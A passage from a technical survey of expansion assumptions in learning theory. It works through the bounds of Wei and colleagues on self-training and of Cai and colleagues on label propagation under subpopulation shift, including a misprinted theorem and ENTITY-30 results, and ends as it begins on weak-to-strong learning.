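Expansion is an assumption about the population, the whole distribution that the data come from. It fails on a training sample. Suppose a class is a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions with a standard deviation of 1/√d in every direction. A typical point is about 1 from the centre, and two random points are about 1.4 apart. Let r be 1/(2√d), so that neighbours are at most 1/√d apart. If d is 10,000, this is 0.01, less than a hundredth of the usual distance between points. In a training set of realistic size,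 no point has another point as a neighbour, so every set of training points is its own neighbourhood and the expansion factor is 1.

The population nevertheless satisfies (0.5, 1.5)-expansion. The proof relies on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, by which a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) has the smallest neighbourhood of all sets with the same probability. Taking the neighbourhood moves the boundary outwards by 1/√d. That is tiny compared with the gaps between points, but it is one standard deviation, and 68% of a Gaussian class lies within one standard deviation of any flat boundary through its centre. A half-space with 50% of the class therefore grows to 84%, a factor of 1.7. One with 20% grows to 56%, a factor of 2.8, and one with 5% grows to 26%, a factor of 5.2.

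The classes can be surprisingly close together. For separation, Wei and colleagues need the centres of two Gaussian classes to be at least about √(log d)/√d apart, up to a constant factor. With 10,000 dimensions, that is about 0.03, although two points of the same class are usually 1.4 apart. Grouping the training points by distance would be hopeless here. No method could do much better than this separation, because the classes become indistinguishable when their centres are much closer than 1/√d. (Gaussian classes always overlap a little, whereas the theory gives each input one true label. Wei and colleagues get around this by assigning each point to its most likely class, which barely changes the bounds when the overlap is small.)

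Photographs don't follow a Gaussian distribution, so Wei and colleagues extend the example to curved surfaces. Each class comes from a generator that turns a Gaussian point with d coordinates into an input with many more coordinates, such as pixels. The generator can bend the space, but it can't stretch or shrink any distance by more than a factor κ. Points that were neighbours before the transformation are therefore at most κ/√d apart after it. They remain neighbours if r = κ/(2√d), and the class again satisfies (0.5, 1.5)-expansion. This r depends on κ and d, but not on the number of pixels. If d is 10,000 and κ is 2, r is 0.01, while typical inputs have a length of at least about 0.5.

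In both examples, the class is a single connected piece. Suppose instead that the class "vehicle" is half cars and half boats, with nothing in between. The set of all cars contains half the class and does not grow, so the class fails (0.5, c)-expansion for every c above 1. It can still satisfy (0.1, 4)-expansion, since a set of cars that makes up 10% of the class can grow to 40% without including any boats.

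A nearest-neighbour method, which passes labels from one training point to the next, needs the training points themselves to expand, and the number of points this requires grows exponentially with the dimension. A network doesn't have this problem, because it can learn to be consistent on inputs it has never seen. The theory needs a proof that consistency on the training sample carries over to the population.

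For this step, Wei and colleagues adapt an existing generalisation bound, which limits how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. It uses the all-layer margin, the smallest disturbance that changes the network's label when one disturbs all its layers at once. Take the smallest margin over all altered versions of each input. With high probability, for every threshold t,

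R(G) ≤ (share of training inputs with margin at most t) + Õ(√q · Σ‖W_i‖ / (t√n)) + smaller terms

Here n is the number of unlabelled inputs, q is the width of the widest hidden layer and ‖W_i‖ is the size of the weights in layer i. The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithms. If the margin halves, it takes four times as many inputs to keep the second term the same. A similar bound covers the student's disagreement with the teacher, so the main theorem also has a version for finite samples. Because of the hidden constants, this version describes how the error scales but does not predict an actual error rate.

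### Finding classes without labels

The simplest result in the paper has no teacher. A learner sees only unlabelled inputs and looks for the division into K classes with the smallest consistency penalty. Giving every input the same label would have no penalty at all, so each predicted class must have a probability larger than the penalty by a factor of 2/(c − 1) or 2, whichever is greater. If the data satisfy (1/2, c)-expansion for some c above 1, and the smallest true class has a probability above μ by the same factor, then

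Err ≤ max{c/(c − 1), 2} · μ

up to the names of the classes, which the learner cannot know. For c = 1.5, the error is at most 3μ.

Suppose the learner draws a boundary through a true class, and one side contains 20% of the class, all of it labelled consistently. With c = 1.5, these inputs have neighbours amounting to at least another 10% of the class. Any of those neighbours with a different label must be inconsistent, because it shares an altered version with an input on the other side of the boundary. Splitting a class therefore makes many inputs inconsistent, and the boundaries that produce the fewest inconsistent inputs run between the classes.

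Here c only has to exceed 1 because wrong pseudolabels cannot affect the learner, but sets containing up to half of a class must expand.

### The guarantee for a student with a teacher

With a teacher, expansion only has to hold for sets no larger than the teacher's errors. Let ā be the teacher's error rate in its worst class. Wei and colleagues assume that ā is below 1/3 and that every class satisfies (ā, c̄)-expansion with c̄ above 3. They then set c to the smaller of c̄ and 1/ā, because a set that makes up a share ā of a class cannot grow by more than a factor of 1/ā.

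Let D(G) be the share of inputs on which the student G disagrees with the teacher. The student minimises

L(G) = (c + 1)/(c − 1) · D(G) + 2c/(c − 1) · R(G) − Err(teacher)

The last term is the same for every student, so it has no effect on training. It is included to make L(G) an upper bound on the student's error (Lemma 4.2). The bound holds for every classifier, not only the best one.

The main theorem follows in one step. For a student that is right everywhere, D(G) equals Err(teacher) and R(G) is at most μ. Substituting these into L(G) leaves 2/(c − 1) · Err(teacher) + 2c/(c − 1) · μ. The student that minimises L(G) has a value no higher than this, and by the lemma its error is no higher either:

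Err(student) ≤ 2/(c − 1) · Err(teacher) + 2c/(c − 1) · μ

The factor 2/(c − 1) is exactly 1 at c = 3 and falls below 1 only when c is larger, so the bound guarantees an improvement over the teacher only when c is above 3. Since c cannot exceed 1/ā, the teacher must therefore be wrong on less than a third of every class.

Suppose the teacher mislabels 20% of every class and c is 5. The student's error is then at most 10% plus 2.5μ. If μ is 1%, this comes to 12.5%, and if μ reaches 4%, the guaranteed improvement is gone. A factor of 5 is also the largest that this teacher allows. It means that the neighbourhood of the teacher's errors in a class covers the entire class. The cap makes the guarantee much better for good teachers than for bad ones. With μ = 0 and the same error rate in every class, these are the best guarantees possible:

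| Teacher's error | Largest possible c | Student's error, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 | 25.7% |
| 20% | 5 | 10% |
| 10% | 10 | 2.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 0.5% |

Gaussian classes can come close to these figures. Wei and colleagues note that tripling the radius in their example gives (0.16, 6)-expansion. For a teacher with a 16% error in every class, the student's error is guaranteed to be at most 6.4% plus 2.4μ, but the larger radius increases μ.

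### How the proof runs

The proof of Lemma 4.2 generalizes the counting argument about 100 inputs. Wei and colleagues explain it for a student that is perfectly consistent and disagrees with the teacher exactly as often as the teacher's labels differ from the true ones. Let M be the set of the teacher's errors, and V the part of M on which the student is also wrong.

Claim 4.4 is about the size of neighbourhoods. If V has a probability above Err(teacher)/(c − 1), then V has more neighbours outside M than it has members, counting only neighbours in the same class. This follows directly from expansion. The neighbourhood of V has a probability of at least c · P(V), and at most Err(teacher) of that can lie inside M. The remainder is

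c · P(V) − Err(teacher) = P(V) + [(c − 1) · P(V) − Err(teacher)]

and the bracket is positive when P(V) is above the threshold.

Claim 4.5 shows that the student disagrees with the teacher on all of these outside neighbours. Each neighbour shares an altered version with a member of V, so a consistent student gives it the same wrong label it gives that member. The teacher labels everything outside M correctly.

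The rest of the proof uses the same count as the 100-input example. The disagreements outside M exceed P(V), and the teacher's errors that the student corrects add Err(teacher) − P(V). The total disagreement is then above Err(teacher), which contradicts the assumption about the student, so P(V) is at most Err(teacher)/(c − 1). The student's new errors outside M have the same bound, and adding the two bounds gives the 2 in the theorem.

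Real students are not perfectly consistent, so the full proof sets aside the inputs on which they are inconsistent. The bound counts the penalty R(G) twice because the student may be wrong on all the inputs set aside, and because these may include neighbours on which it would otherwise have had to disagree with the teacher. Suppose c is 5 and the teacher's error is 20%, so the threshold for P(V) is 5%. If a student disagrees with the teacher on 19% of inputs and is inconsistent on 1%, the bound on its error is 2 × (5% + 1%) + 19% − 20% = 11%.

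### Mistakes that do not expand

The requirement that every small set expands is stricter than the proof needs. In the appendix, Wei and colleagues prove the result from a weaker condition, additive expansion. The teacher's errors M satisfy (q, α)-additive expansion if every subset V of M with a probability above q has enough neighbours of the same class outside M:

P(N(V) outside M) > P(V) + α

This relaxes the assumption by requiring only sets of teacher errors with probability greater than q to expand.

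Suppose the teacher mislabels 20% of a class, including every picture in an isolated group that makes up 2% of the class. This group has no neighbours outside itself, so the class fails the original condition for any c above 1. If the teacher's other errors expand by a factor of 5, the additive condition holds with q = 7% and α = 0. A perfectly consistent student that fits the pseudolabels as well as the true labels do then has an error of at most 2q. The isolated group therefore raises the error bound from the 10% above to 14%.

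The number α allows for a student that fits less well. The proof requires the student to disagree with the teacher or be inconsistent on at most a fraction Err(teacher) + α of inputs. Ordinary expansion implies additive expansion for a range of pairs of q and α, where a larger α comes with a larger q. For example, with c = 5 and a 20% teacher error, the pair can be q = 5% and α = 0, or q = 7.5% and α = 10%. The proof of Lemma 4.2 uses the pair that matches how well a given student fits.

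### Repeated rounds

The theorem describes one round of training, after which the student could become the teacher. Suppose c stays at 5 and μ is 0.1%. Each round then halves the error bound and adds 0.25 percentage points, so a 20% error falls to at most 10.25%, then 5.4%, then 2.9%. The bound levels off at 2cμ/(c − 3), which is 0.5% here. This works only if the condition still covers the errors of every new teacher. The theorem bounds the student's overall error, but ā is the error in the worst class, which could be high even for a student with few errors if most of them are in one small class. However, c may rise from round to round, because smaller sets of errors often expand by more.

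Wei and colleagues don't analyse repeated rounds of self-training. Min, Ge and Tai (2022) point out this gap in *Why the pseudo label based semi-supervised learning algorithm is effective?* and derive a rate per round without using expansion. They assume that a network trained on mostly correct labels and a small share of random ones will fit the correct labels and ignore the random ones. If the network can do this with up to one random label for every four correct ones, their result requires the teacher's error to be below 20%. A single round with unlimited unlabelled data then gives the student the same error bound as training on true labels. With limited data, the part of the bound that depends on sample size is about 1.3 times as large as with true labels if the teacher's error is 10%, and 4 times as large if it is 19%.

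This conclusion is stronger than that of Wei and colleagues, but it depends heavily on the assumption. A teacher tends to make the same mistake on similar inputs, so its errors are not random, but the derivation counts them together with the random labels against the one-in-four limit. Expansion allows for errors that follow a pattern, as long as the neighbourhoods of the misclassified inputs extend far enough beyond those inputs.

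*How does unlabeled data improve generalization in self-training?* (2022) studies repeated rounds of self-training for networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs. Each round shrinks the distance between the learned weights and a point near the true weights by a constant factor, and more unlabelled data brings that point closer to the true weights. The paper can track the weights from round to round because it makes strong assumptions about the network and the data. The expansion theorem, by contrast, applies to any classifier but describes only the best one.

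### Other uses of the theorem

Several later papers reuse the theorem by changing what counts as an input, a neighbour or an error. *Multimodal Knowledge Expansion* (2021) uses a teacher that takes one kind of data as input and a student that takes two. It assumes that the two kinds are independent given the label, as Blum and Mitchell did for the two views of a web page, and that the product of their expansion factors is above 5. For example, two factors of 2.5 are enough together, since their product is 6.25, but neither would be enough alone.

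*Enhancing Counterfactual Classification via Self-Training* (2021) applies the theorem to pairs of a case and an action, and alters only the case. It requires an expansion factor above 5, whereas the current version of the theorem requires only a factor above 3. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) treats some errors as worse than others, and weights both the expansion condition and the consistency penalty accordingly. It also requires a factor above 3.

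### Testing the objective

Wei and colleagues tested the expansion assumption itself with an image generator. In a separate experiment, they checked whether each part of their objective helps in practice. They trained a teacher on one collection of labelled images and had it label a different collection. To approximate the consistency penalty, they used virtual adversarial training, which searches for the small change to an image that most affects the network's output and penalises that effect. These are the accuracies on the second collection:

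| Labelled images → unlabelled images | Teacher | Student, pseudolabels only | With consistency penalty | With all additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits → house numbers | 35.8% | 38.3% | 41.7% | 46.8% |
| Handwritten digits → the same on coloured backgrounds | 57.3% | 60.7% | 79.8% | 93.8% |
| House numbers → handwritten digits | 85.4% | 92.3% | 97.6% | 98.9% |
| Computer-generated digits → house numbers | 86.3% | 90.6% | 93.4% | 94.8% |
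| Computer-generated traffic signs → real ones | 77.8% | 85.7% | 90.5% | 95.4% |
| Object photographs → a second collection | 58.7% | 62.0% | 62.3% | 67.0% |

The last column includes two additions. One encourages large margins, so that consistency on the training images carries over to new ones. The other lets the student ignore the share of pseudolabels it fits worst and choose its own confident labels for those images. This follows the theory, in which an ideal student rejects exactly the wrong pseudolabels. The pseudolabels are still essential. When Wei and colleagues removed them and kept everything else, the student did worse than the teacher on five of the six pairs.

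The consistency penalty improves the results in every row, as expected from the theorem. In three rows, the student improves even though the teacher is wrong on more than 40% of images, well above the theorem's limit of one third. Students trained on pseudolabels without the penalty also improve, so ordinary training may already make networks consistent to some degree. The figures are somewhat optimistic because Wei and colleagues used labelled images from the second collection to choose the training settings and when to stop. Most of the figures also come from a single run.

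### What it costs to allow wrong labels

The co-training theorem of Balcan and colleagues assumed that a confident label was never wrong. Here the teacher may mislabel up to a third of each class, and its errors may follow any pattern that expands. A single minimisation replaces the many rounds of co-training. Its objective compares the student with all the pseudolabels at once, so errors cannot build up as they did in the model of noisy co-training. Wei and colleagues also derive how many unlabelled inputs a network needs, whereas the 2004 theorem assumed learners with a very low error on their training data.

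Co-training could start from a confident set containing 1% of the class, but here the teacher has to label nearly all inputs. Even if unlabelled inputs counted as errors, it would have to label more than two thirds of every class. Lang and colleagues show that the bound does not easily extend to teachers that abstain often.

The theorem also applies only to the classifier that minimises the objective, and no proof shows that training a network will find it. The objective counts all-or-nothing disagreements and inconsistencies, but in practice training uses gradient descent to minimise smooth substitutes for these counts. Lemma 4.2 covers any trained network, but calculating an error bound from it requires the teacher's true error rate, the expansion factor and the exact consistency penalty.

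The expansion factor c also appears in the training objective, and nobody knows its value for real photographs. This is a minor problem because only the ratio of the two weights, 2c/(c + 1), affects training. The ratio lies between 1.5 and 2 for c > 3, so one can set it to 2. Lemma 4.2 then implies that the student's error is at most 2/(c − 1) · Err(teacher) + 2(c + 1)/(c − 1) · μ for any c > 3. For c = 5, setting the ratio to 2 only raises the last term from 2.5μ to 3μ. One still needs c to know how much improvement to expect.

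Requiring worst-case consistency is a more serious drawback. An input counts as inconsistent if a single point in B(x) gets a different label, even if a random alteration would almost never produce that point. At c = 5, every 1% of inputs that are inconsistent adds 2.5 percentage points to the bound on the student's error. If 8% are inconsistent, they add 20 points, which equals the error of a teacher that is wrong on a fifth of its inputs. Lang and colleagues object that this requirement restricts the bound to students trained to resist adversarial changes, and they prove a version for students whose labels only have to agree on most neighbouring inputs.

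## Domain adaptation: expansion that joins a labelled source to an unlabelled target

In domain adaptation, the labelled data come from one distribution, the source, but the classifier has to work on another, the target, where all inputs are unlabelled. Self-training can handle this by training a teacher on the source and using it to label the target. Wei and colleagues' guarantee then depends on how accurate the teacher is on the target, on which it was not trained. *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) changes the expansion condition so that the teacher's labels only have to be informative on the source. The labels then reach the target through neighbouring inputs.

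### Subpopulation shift

In subpopulation shift, the classes stay the same but the mix within each class changes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Distributional Matching Based Domain Adaptation*, give the example of a classifier that tells vehicles from people. The vehicles are 50% cars and 50% motorcycles in the source, but 10% cars and 90% motorcycles in the target.

One older remedy, importance weighting, counts each source motorcycle 1.8 times and each source car 0.2 times, so that the source has the same mix as the target. This works only if the source contains everything that occurs in the target. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) studies the case where it doesn't. For example, a model learns the class "dog" from poodles and terriers and then has to recognise Dalmatians, which no weighting of the source can supply.

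Another remedy, distribution matching, trains a network to turn source and target inputs into features with the same distribution, in the hope that a classifier that works on the source features will also work on the target features. Li and colleagues show how this can fail. Suppose vehicles make up half the source inputs and 70% of the target inputs, and the rest are people. If the features match perfectly and the classifier is right on the whole source, it labels half the target inputs as vehicles. At least 20% of the target inputs are then vehicles labelled "person", so the accuracy is at most 80%. Matching can also fail when only the mix within a class changes. If motorcycles are more common in the target than in the source, the network may give some of them the features of people, and the classifier will then label them "person".

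In self-training, the problem is instead that the teacher may be of little use on the target. When Santurkar and colleagues tested standard image classifiers on groups missing from the training data, accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases. On one of the same tasks, Cai and colleagues trained a network on the source that was right on 91.9% of source images but only 56.7% of target images. The self-training bound requires a teacher that is wrong on less than a third of every class. This teacher's average error is 43%, so it must exceed the limit in at least one class, and the bound does not apply. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports a similar problem in weak-to-strong learning, where strong students usually gain less when their weak teacher was trained on a different distribution.

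### Expansion within matched pairs

Cai and colleagues divide the source into groups S₁, S₂, … and the target into matching groups T₁, T₂, and so on. All inputs in Sᵢ and Tᵢ have the same true label, and different pairs don't overlap. A class can consist of many pairs. Within the class "dog", for instance, Sᵢ could be poodles eating dog food and Tᵢ Labradors eating meat. Only the proof uses the pairs, so nobody has to identify them before training.

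The neighbourhood of an input now contains only inputs from the same pair. Multiplicative expansion is the (a, c)-expansion of Wei and colleagues applied to each pair instead of each class, with source and target counting equally. The theorem assumes this for a = 1/2 and some c above 1, so every set that makes up at most half of a pair must grow by a factor of at least c or fill the pair. If Sᵢ and Tᵢ have no inputs in common, Sᵢ makes up exactly half of its pair, so it must expand into Tᵢ, which connects the source to the target. With c = 1.5, for example, the neighbours of Sᵢ must include at least half of Tᵢ.

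The new condition no longer requires whole classes to expand. A "vehicle" class made up of cars and boats fails (1/2, c)-expansion as a whole, but it can satisfy the new condition if source cars are connected to target cars and source boats to target boats.

### A margin on the source and a hard limit on inconsistency

The teacher must favour the true label yᵢ in every source group by a margin γ above 0:

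P(teacher gives yᵢ) ≥ P(teacher gives k) + γ for every wrong label k

Both probabilities are taken within Sᵢ. With two labels and γ = 0.5, the teacher must be right on at least 75% of each source group. With more labels and a smaller γ, it can be wrong on most of a group. For example, if it gives the true label to 40% of a group and each of three wrong labels to 20%, the margin is 0.2 even though the error is 60%. The teacher's labels on the target don't matter and could all be wrong.

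Cai and colleagues also change the training objective. Wei and colleagues added the consistency penalty R(G) to the student's disagreement with the teacher, so a student could accept some inconsistency in return for a better fit. Here the student minimises its disagreement with the teacher on the source, subject to a hard limit:

R(G) ≤ μ

R(G) now weights source and target equally. As before, the true labelling's penalty is also at most μ, so a student that is right everywhere stays within the limit.

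The argument is simplest when μ is 0. The student is then perfectly consistent, and since every set of up to half a pair has neighbours outside itself, the student must give the whole pair a single label. Because of the margin, the true label fits the teacher best on Sᵢ. The student therefore labels every source group and its paired target group correctly. The teacher's mistakes on the target have no effect, because the student is fitted to the teacher only on the source.

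### The bound on the target error

When μ is above 0, the bound also depends on r, the largest ratio, over all pairs, of Tᵢ's share of the target to Sᵢ's share of the source. If half the inputs in both domains are vehicles, Li and colleagues' motorcycles go from 25% of the source to 45% of the target, so r is 1.8. Importance weighting requires a limit on this ratio for individual inputs, but here the limit applies only to whole groups. The source can lack Dalmatians if it has some other group of dogs to pair with them. A target group without a source partner would make r infinite.

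Theorem 2.1 states that the student's error on the target is at most

max{(c + 1)/(c − 1), 3} · 8rμ/γ

Suppose c = 2, r = 1, μ = 0.001 and γ = 0.5. The first factor is then 3, and the error is at most 3 × 8 × 0.001/0.5 = 4.8%. A larger c doesn't lower this bound, because the first factor is never below 3. With c = 1.5 the bound is 8%, and with c = 1.1 it is 33.6%. If r is 1.8, as for the motorcycles, the bound for c = 2 rises from 4.8% to 8.6%.

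The bound is very sensitive to μ. With c = 2, r = 1 and γ = 0.5, every 1% of inconsistent inputs adds 48 percentage points to the bound, compared with 2.5 points in the self-training bound at c = 5. A student that is inconsistent on just over 2% of inputs therefore has no guarantee. Lang and colleagues raise the same objection here for this reason: the student must be very robust to adversarial changes.

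### The proof in three steps

The proof first shows that the student gives nearly all inputs in each pair the same label. A pair's majority label is the most common label among the inputs on which the student is consistent. Every input in the pair that the student labels differently belongs to the minority set.

Consider the consistent inputs in the minority set. Their labels can be divided into two batches so that neither batch contains more than half of any pair, which means the expansion condition covers both. If a neighbour of a batch is itself consistent, it has the same label as the input it neighbours, so it already belongs to the batch. All neighbours outside the batch must therefore be inconsistent, and at most a share μ of all inputs is inconsistent. With c = 2, a batch has at least as many neighbours outside itself as it has members, so each batch is at most μ. The two batches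 and the inconsistent inputs together make up at most 3μ, which is 0.3% in the example. For general c, the limit is

C = max{(c + 1)/(c − 1), 3} · μ

With only two labels, a single batch is enough. The minority set is then at most 2μ, and the bound falls from 4.8% to 3.2%.

The first step doesn't use the teacher, so the majority label of a pair could be wrong. The second step concerns source groups where the student's disagreement with the teacher exceeds the teacher's own error by more than γ/2, which is 25 percentage points in the example. The student's total disagreement with the teacher is no higher than the teacher's total error, so its disagreement must be below the teacher's error in other groups to offset this excess.

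The student can gain only on inputs in the minority set, because the margin ensures that no single label fits the teacher better than the true one. These inputs make up at most 0.3% of the combined data, and so at most 0.6% of the source. If the student loses more than 25 points on each badly fitting group and gains at most 0.6% in total, those groups make up at most 0.6%/0.25 = 2.4% of the source. In general, their share is at most 4C/γ.

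The last step converts this into target errors. For the badly fitting groups, the proof assumes that the student is wrong on the entire target group. With r = 1, this adds errors on at most 2.4% of the target.

The student fits the teacher well on the remaining groups, but its majority label could still be wrong. If it is, the teacher disagrees with the majority label on more of Sᵢ than it disagrees with the true label, by at least γ. The student's disagreement with the teacher exceeds the teacher's error by at most γ/2, so the student must depart from its own majority label on at least γ/2 of the group, here 25%. These inputs belong to the minority set, which is at most 0.6% of the source, so such groups make up at most 2.4% of the source. Where the majority label is right, only the minority inputs are errors. They count towards the same 0.6% but add less error per input, so all the well-fitting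 groups together contribute at most 2.4% error. Adding the 2.4% from the poorly fitting groups gives a bound of 4.8%, or 8rC/γ in general.

The theorem concerns the best student on unlimited data. Cai and colleagues also prove a finite-sample version, using the margin bounds of Wei and colleagues. This version allows for a student that fits the teacher's labels slightly worse than the true labelling does. In the example, if the student disagrees with the teacher on 0.1% more of the source than the true labelling does, the bound rises by 0.8 percentage points.

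### Constant expansion and a misprinted theorem

Multiplicative expansion requires every small set to grow, however tiny it is. Cai and colleagues also use a weaker condition, constant expansion, which Wei and colleagues had introduced in an appendix. Data satisfy (q, ξ)-constant expansion if

P(N(A)) ≥ P(A) + min{ξ, P(A)}

for every set A that has a probability of at least q and contains at most half of each pair. P is the probability over source and target together, so A may be spread over many pairs. A large set only has to gain a fixed amount ξ, and sets below q don't have to grow at all. With q = 0.5% and ξ = 0.1%, for instance, a set containing 2% of the data only needs a neighbourhood of 2.1%. Multiplicative expansion with a factor c implies constant expansion for any ξ, with q = ξ/(c − 1).

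The second theorem in the paper, Theorem 2.2, assumes constant expansion with ξ = μ. As printed, it bounds the target error by

(2 · max{q, μ} + μ) · 8rμ/γ

This has one factor of μ too many. The paper's own lemmas limit the minority set to C = 2 · max{q, μ} + μ and the target error to 8rC/γ, which together give

(2 · max{q, μ} + μ) · 8r/γ

The finite-sample version in the same paper has this form, without the extra μ. The worked example also shows that the printed bound can't be right. With c = 2 and μ = 0.1%, multiplicative expansion implies constant expansion with q = 0.1%. The printed formula would then guarantee an error of at most 0.0048%, which is a thousand times lower than the first theorem's bound even though the assumption is weaker. The corrected formula gives 4.8%, the same as the first theorem.

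In the corrected theorem, the error bound vanishes as μ goes to 0 only if q also goes to 0, whereas with the extra factor it would vanish whatever q is. With q = 0.5%, r = 1 and γ = 0.5, the corrected bound is 17.6% at μ = 0.1% and never falls below 16%, however small μ is. The bound depends on q because a set smaller than q may have no neighbours outside itself, in which case a consistent student can give it any label.

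### Connecting source and target through a third data set

Source and target may be too far apart to be neighbours. If the labelled photographs of dogs were taken in daylight and the target photographs at night, a large unlabelled collection that includes photographs taken at dusk could connect them. Cai and colleagues extend the theorem to this case by adding a third distribution U, with a group Uᵢ that contains both Sᵢ and Tᵢ. Expansion and consistency must now hold on U, and the student still fits the teacher on the source.

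U must also cover the source and the target well enough. No part of Sᵢ or Tᵢ may be more than κ times as likely there as it is in Uᵢ. The bound becomes

max{(c + 1)/(c − 1), 3} · 4κrμ/γ

If U is an equal mixture of source and target, κ is 2 and the bound is the original one. If the daylight photographs make up a tenth of Uᵢ, the night photographs make up another tenth, and U covers both evenly, κ is 10. The 4.8% then rises to 24%, because inconsistent inputs that are rare in U could be concentrated in the target. U could also combine several source domains, only some of which have labels.

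When source, target and U are all the same distribution, κ is 1 and the setting is ordinary self-training, so the bound of Cai and colleagues can be compared directly with the earlier one of Wei and colleagues. Suppose there are two labels, the teacher is wrong on 25% of each class, and any quarter of a class has the entire class as its neighbourhood. The earlier bound, with c = 4, is then 16.7% + 2.7μ, and the later one is 24μ. At μ = 0.1%, the earlier bound is 16.9% and the later one is 2.4%. The earlier bound is tighter at μ = 1%, where it is 19.3% compared with 24%.

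The newer bound can remove the teacher's error completely because it assumes that larger sets expand and that the student's inconsistency stays within a strict limit. Wei and colleagues had already noted that a student trained on pseudolabels could have a guarantee like the one for their teacher-free method if sets of up to half a class expanded and the student's consistency penalty was low.

Keeping μ small may be hard when the two domains look very different. A photograph of a dog may look more like a photograph of a cat than like a drawing of a dog, so neighbourhoods wide enough to connect drawings to photographs could also connect dogs to cats. *Beyond Separability* (2022) criticises this requirement and uses a weaker one to analyse contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise related inputs. Cai and colleagues note that closeness can be measured between a network's features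 instead of pixels, and their experiment relies on this.

### The ENTITY-30 experiment

Santurkar and colleagues built the ENTITY-30 task from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each of its 30 broad classes, such as insects or carnivores, combines eight of ImageNet's original classes. The insect class, for example, includes flies and leafhoppers. A random split assigns some of the eight to the source and the others to the target, so the target contains only kinds of object that are missing from the source. Human annotators who sorted images into one of two unnamed classes did about equally well on source and target.

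Cai and colleagues used 157,487 labelled source images and 150,341 unlabelled target images. They compared a network trained only on the source with two distribution-matching methods, DANN and MDD, and with FixMatch. FixMatch takes the label that a network confidently gives to a slightly altered image and trains the network to give the same label to a heavily altered copy. All four started from a network that had learned features from ImageNet without labels. These are the average accuracies over three runs:

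| Method | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | 91.9% | 56.7% |
| DANN | 92.8% | 61.0% |
| MDD | 92.7% | 64.0% |
| FixMatch | 90.9% | 72.6% |

FixMatch improves target accuracy by almost 16 percentage points over training on the source alone, and by more than 8 over MDD, the better matching method. Part of this gain comes from an addition that the theory doesn't cover, which pushes the predicted class shares towards those of the labelled data. Without it, FixMatch reaches 68.5%, still 4.5 points above MDD. Cai and colleagues also tried three weights for FixMatch's consistency loss, but ran DANN and MDD with their default settings.

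On two older collections, where the domains differ mainly in style, Cai and colleagues trained with MDD first and then with FixMatch. Average accuracy rose only from 89.2% to 89.8% on one and from 68.0% to 69.6% on the other.

These experiments test the method, not the expansion assumption. Cai and colleagues expected related kinds of object to lie close together in feature space, but they did not measure the expansion factor or μ. FixMatch also has no hard limit on inconsistency, and it checks random alterations instead of searching for the worst one. The experiments also did not test whether a student can correct a teacher's errors on the source, because the source labels were correct.

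With true labels, γ is 1. If r is also 1 and c is at least 2, μ must be at most about 1.1% for the theorem to guarantee the 27.4% target error that FixMatch reached. Nobody has checked whether only about 1.1% of these photographs, or fewer, have an altered version that the network labels differently.

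## Weak-to-strong learning: expansion between correctly and wrongly labelled inputs

The student in the ENTITY-30 experiment had no teacher errors to correct, whereas correcting them is the main task in weak-to-strong learning. There, the teacher is weaker than the student, and nobody has better labels.

### The experiments of 2023

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI made this a research topic in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They were thinking of a future in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves, and used small language models supervising large ones as a stand-in. They trained a small model, the teacher, on true labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained the larger model on true labels to see how well it could do at best. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75%,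 and the larger model trained on true labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the other two.

Students beat their teachers in almost every combination of sizes, but the margin varied widely. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest teachers recovered almost nothing, while a student not much larger than its teacher could recover over 40%. In predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. On the language tasks, adding a training term that rewards a student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher's labels, raised the median recovery from about 25% of the gap to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student.

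Burns and colleagues also examined how much students copied their teachers. Students' rate of agreement with their teacher was often higher than the teacher's accuracy, so those students must have repeated some of its errors. Larger students had more capacity to copy, but they repeated fewer errors than smaller ones. In initial tests with artificial teachers, students did better when the teacher's errors were harder to imitate.

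Lang and colleagues try to explain what makes an error hard for a student to imitate. The film-review rule wrongly labels "Watching it was an incredible burden" positive, but correctly labels the paraphrase "Watching it was a horrible burden" negative. A student that gives paraphrases the same label can't agree with the rule on both.

### Why a fixed teacher is not a noisy one

We could treat the teacher's errors as noise and draw on the large theory of learning from noisy labels. In its simplest model, every label in a class flips with the same probability. Other models let the probability vary with the input.

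The teacher is a fixed function of the input, so the probability of an error is 1 on the review about the incredible burden and 0 on a review that the rule gets right. Lang and colleagues argue that none of the usual noise models describes these errors well.

Theories written for labelling rules have another problem. One, by Ratner and colleagues, assumes that once you know the rule's label, the text gives no further information about the true label. If that were so, no student could gain anything by reading the text.

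A later bound by Fu and colleagues doesn't allow for improvement either. Lang and colleagues work it out for the film reviews, assuming that both classes are equally common and that the rule has the same error rate α on each. The analysis behind the bound uses only the rule's label, so it treats a review that the rule labels negative as negative with probability 1 − α. If the label is correct, the probabilities of the two labels are each off by α, which makes 2α in total. If it is wrong, they are off by 2(1 − α) in total. The average over all labelled reviews is

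(1 − α) · 2α + α · 2(1 − α) = 4α(1 − α)

and the bound on the student's error is at least this large. For a rule that is wrong on 20% of reviews, that is 64%. The bound falls below the rule's own error only if the rule is wrong more than 75% of the time. It also takes no account of which student one trains, so it can't distinguish the bag-of-words classifier, which copies the rule, from the SentenceBERT classifier, which can improve on it.

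### Expansion as a share of each region

Lang and colleagues look at one group of inputs at a time, such as all negative reviews that the rule labels. The inputs in a group share one true label. The teacher's label is right on part of the group, the correct region, and wrong on the rest, the wrong region. The wrong region makes up a share α of the group, and the theory assumes that α is below one half. (The rule abstains on 94% of reviews, which need a separate guarantee.)

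The new definition concerns two regions, A and B. Sets in B expand into A if every set U in B with P(U | B) > q satisfies

P(N(U) | A) > c · P(U | B)

P(U | B) is the share of B that U takes up, and P(N(U) | A) is the share of A made up of neighbours of U. Lang and colleagues write the pair as (A, B), listing the region that the sets expand into first.

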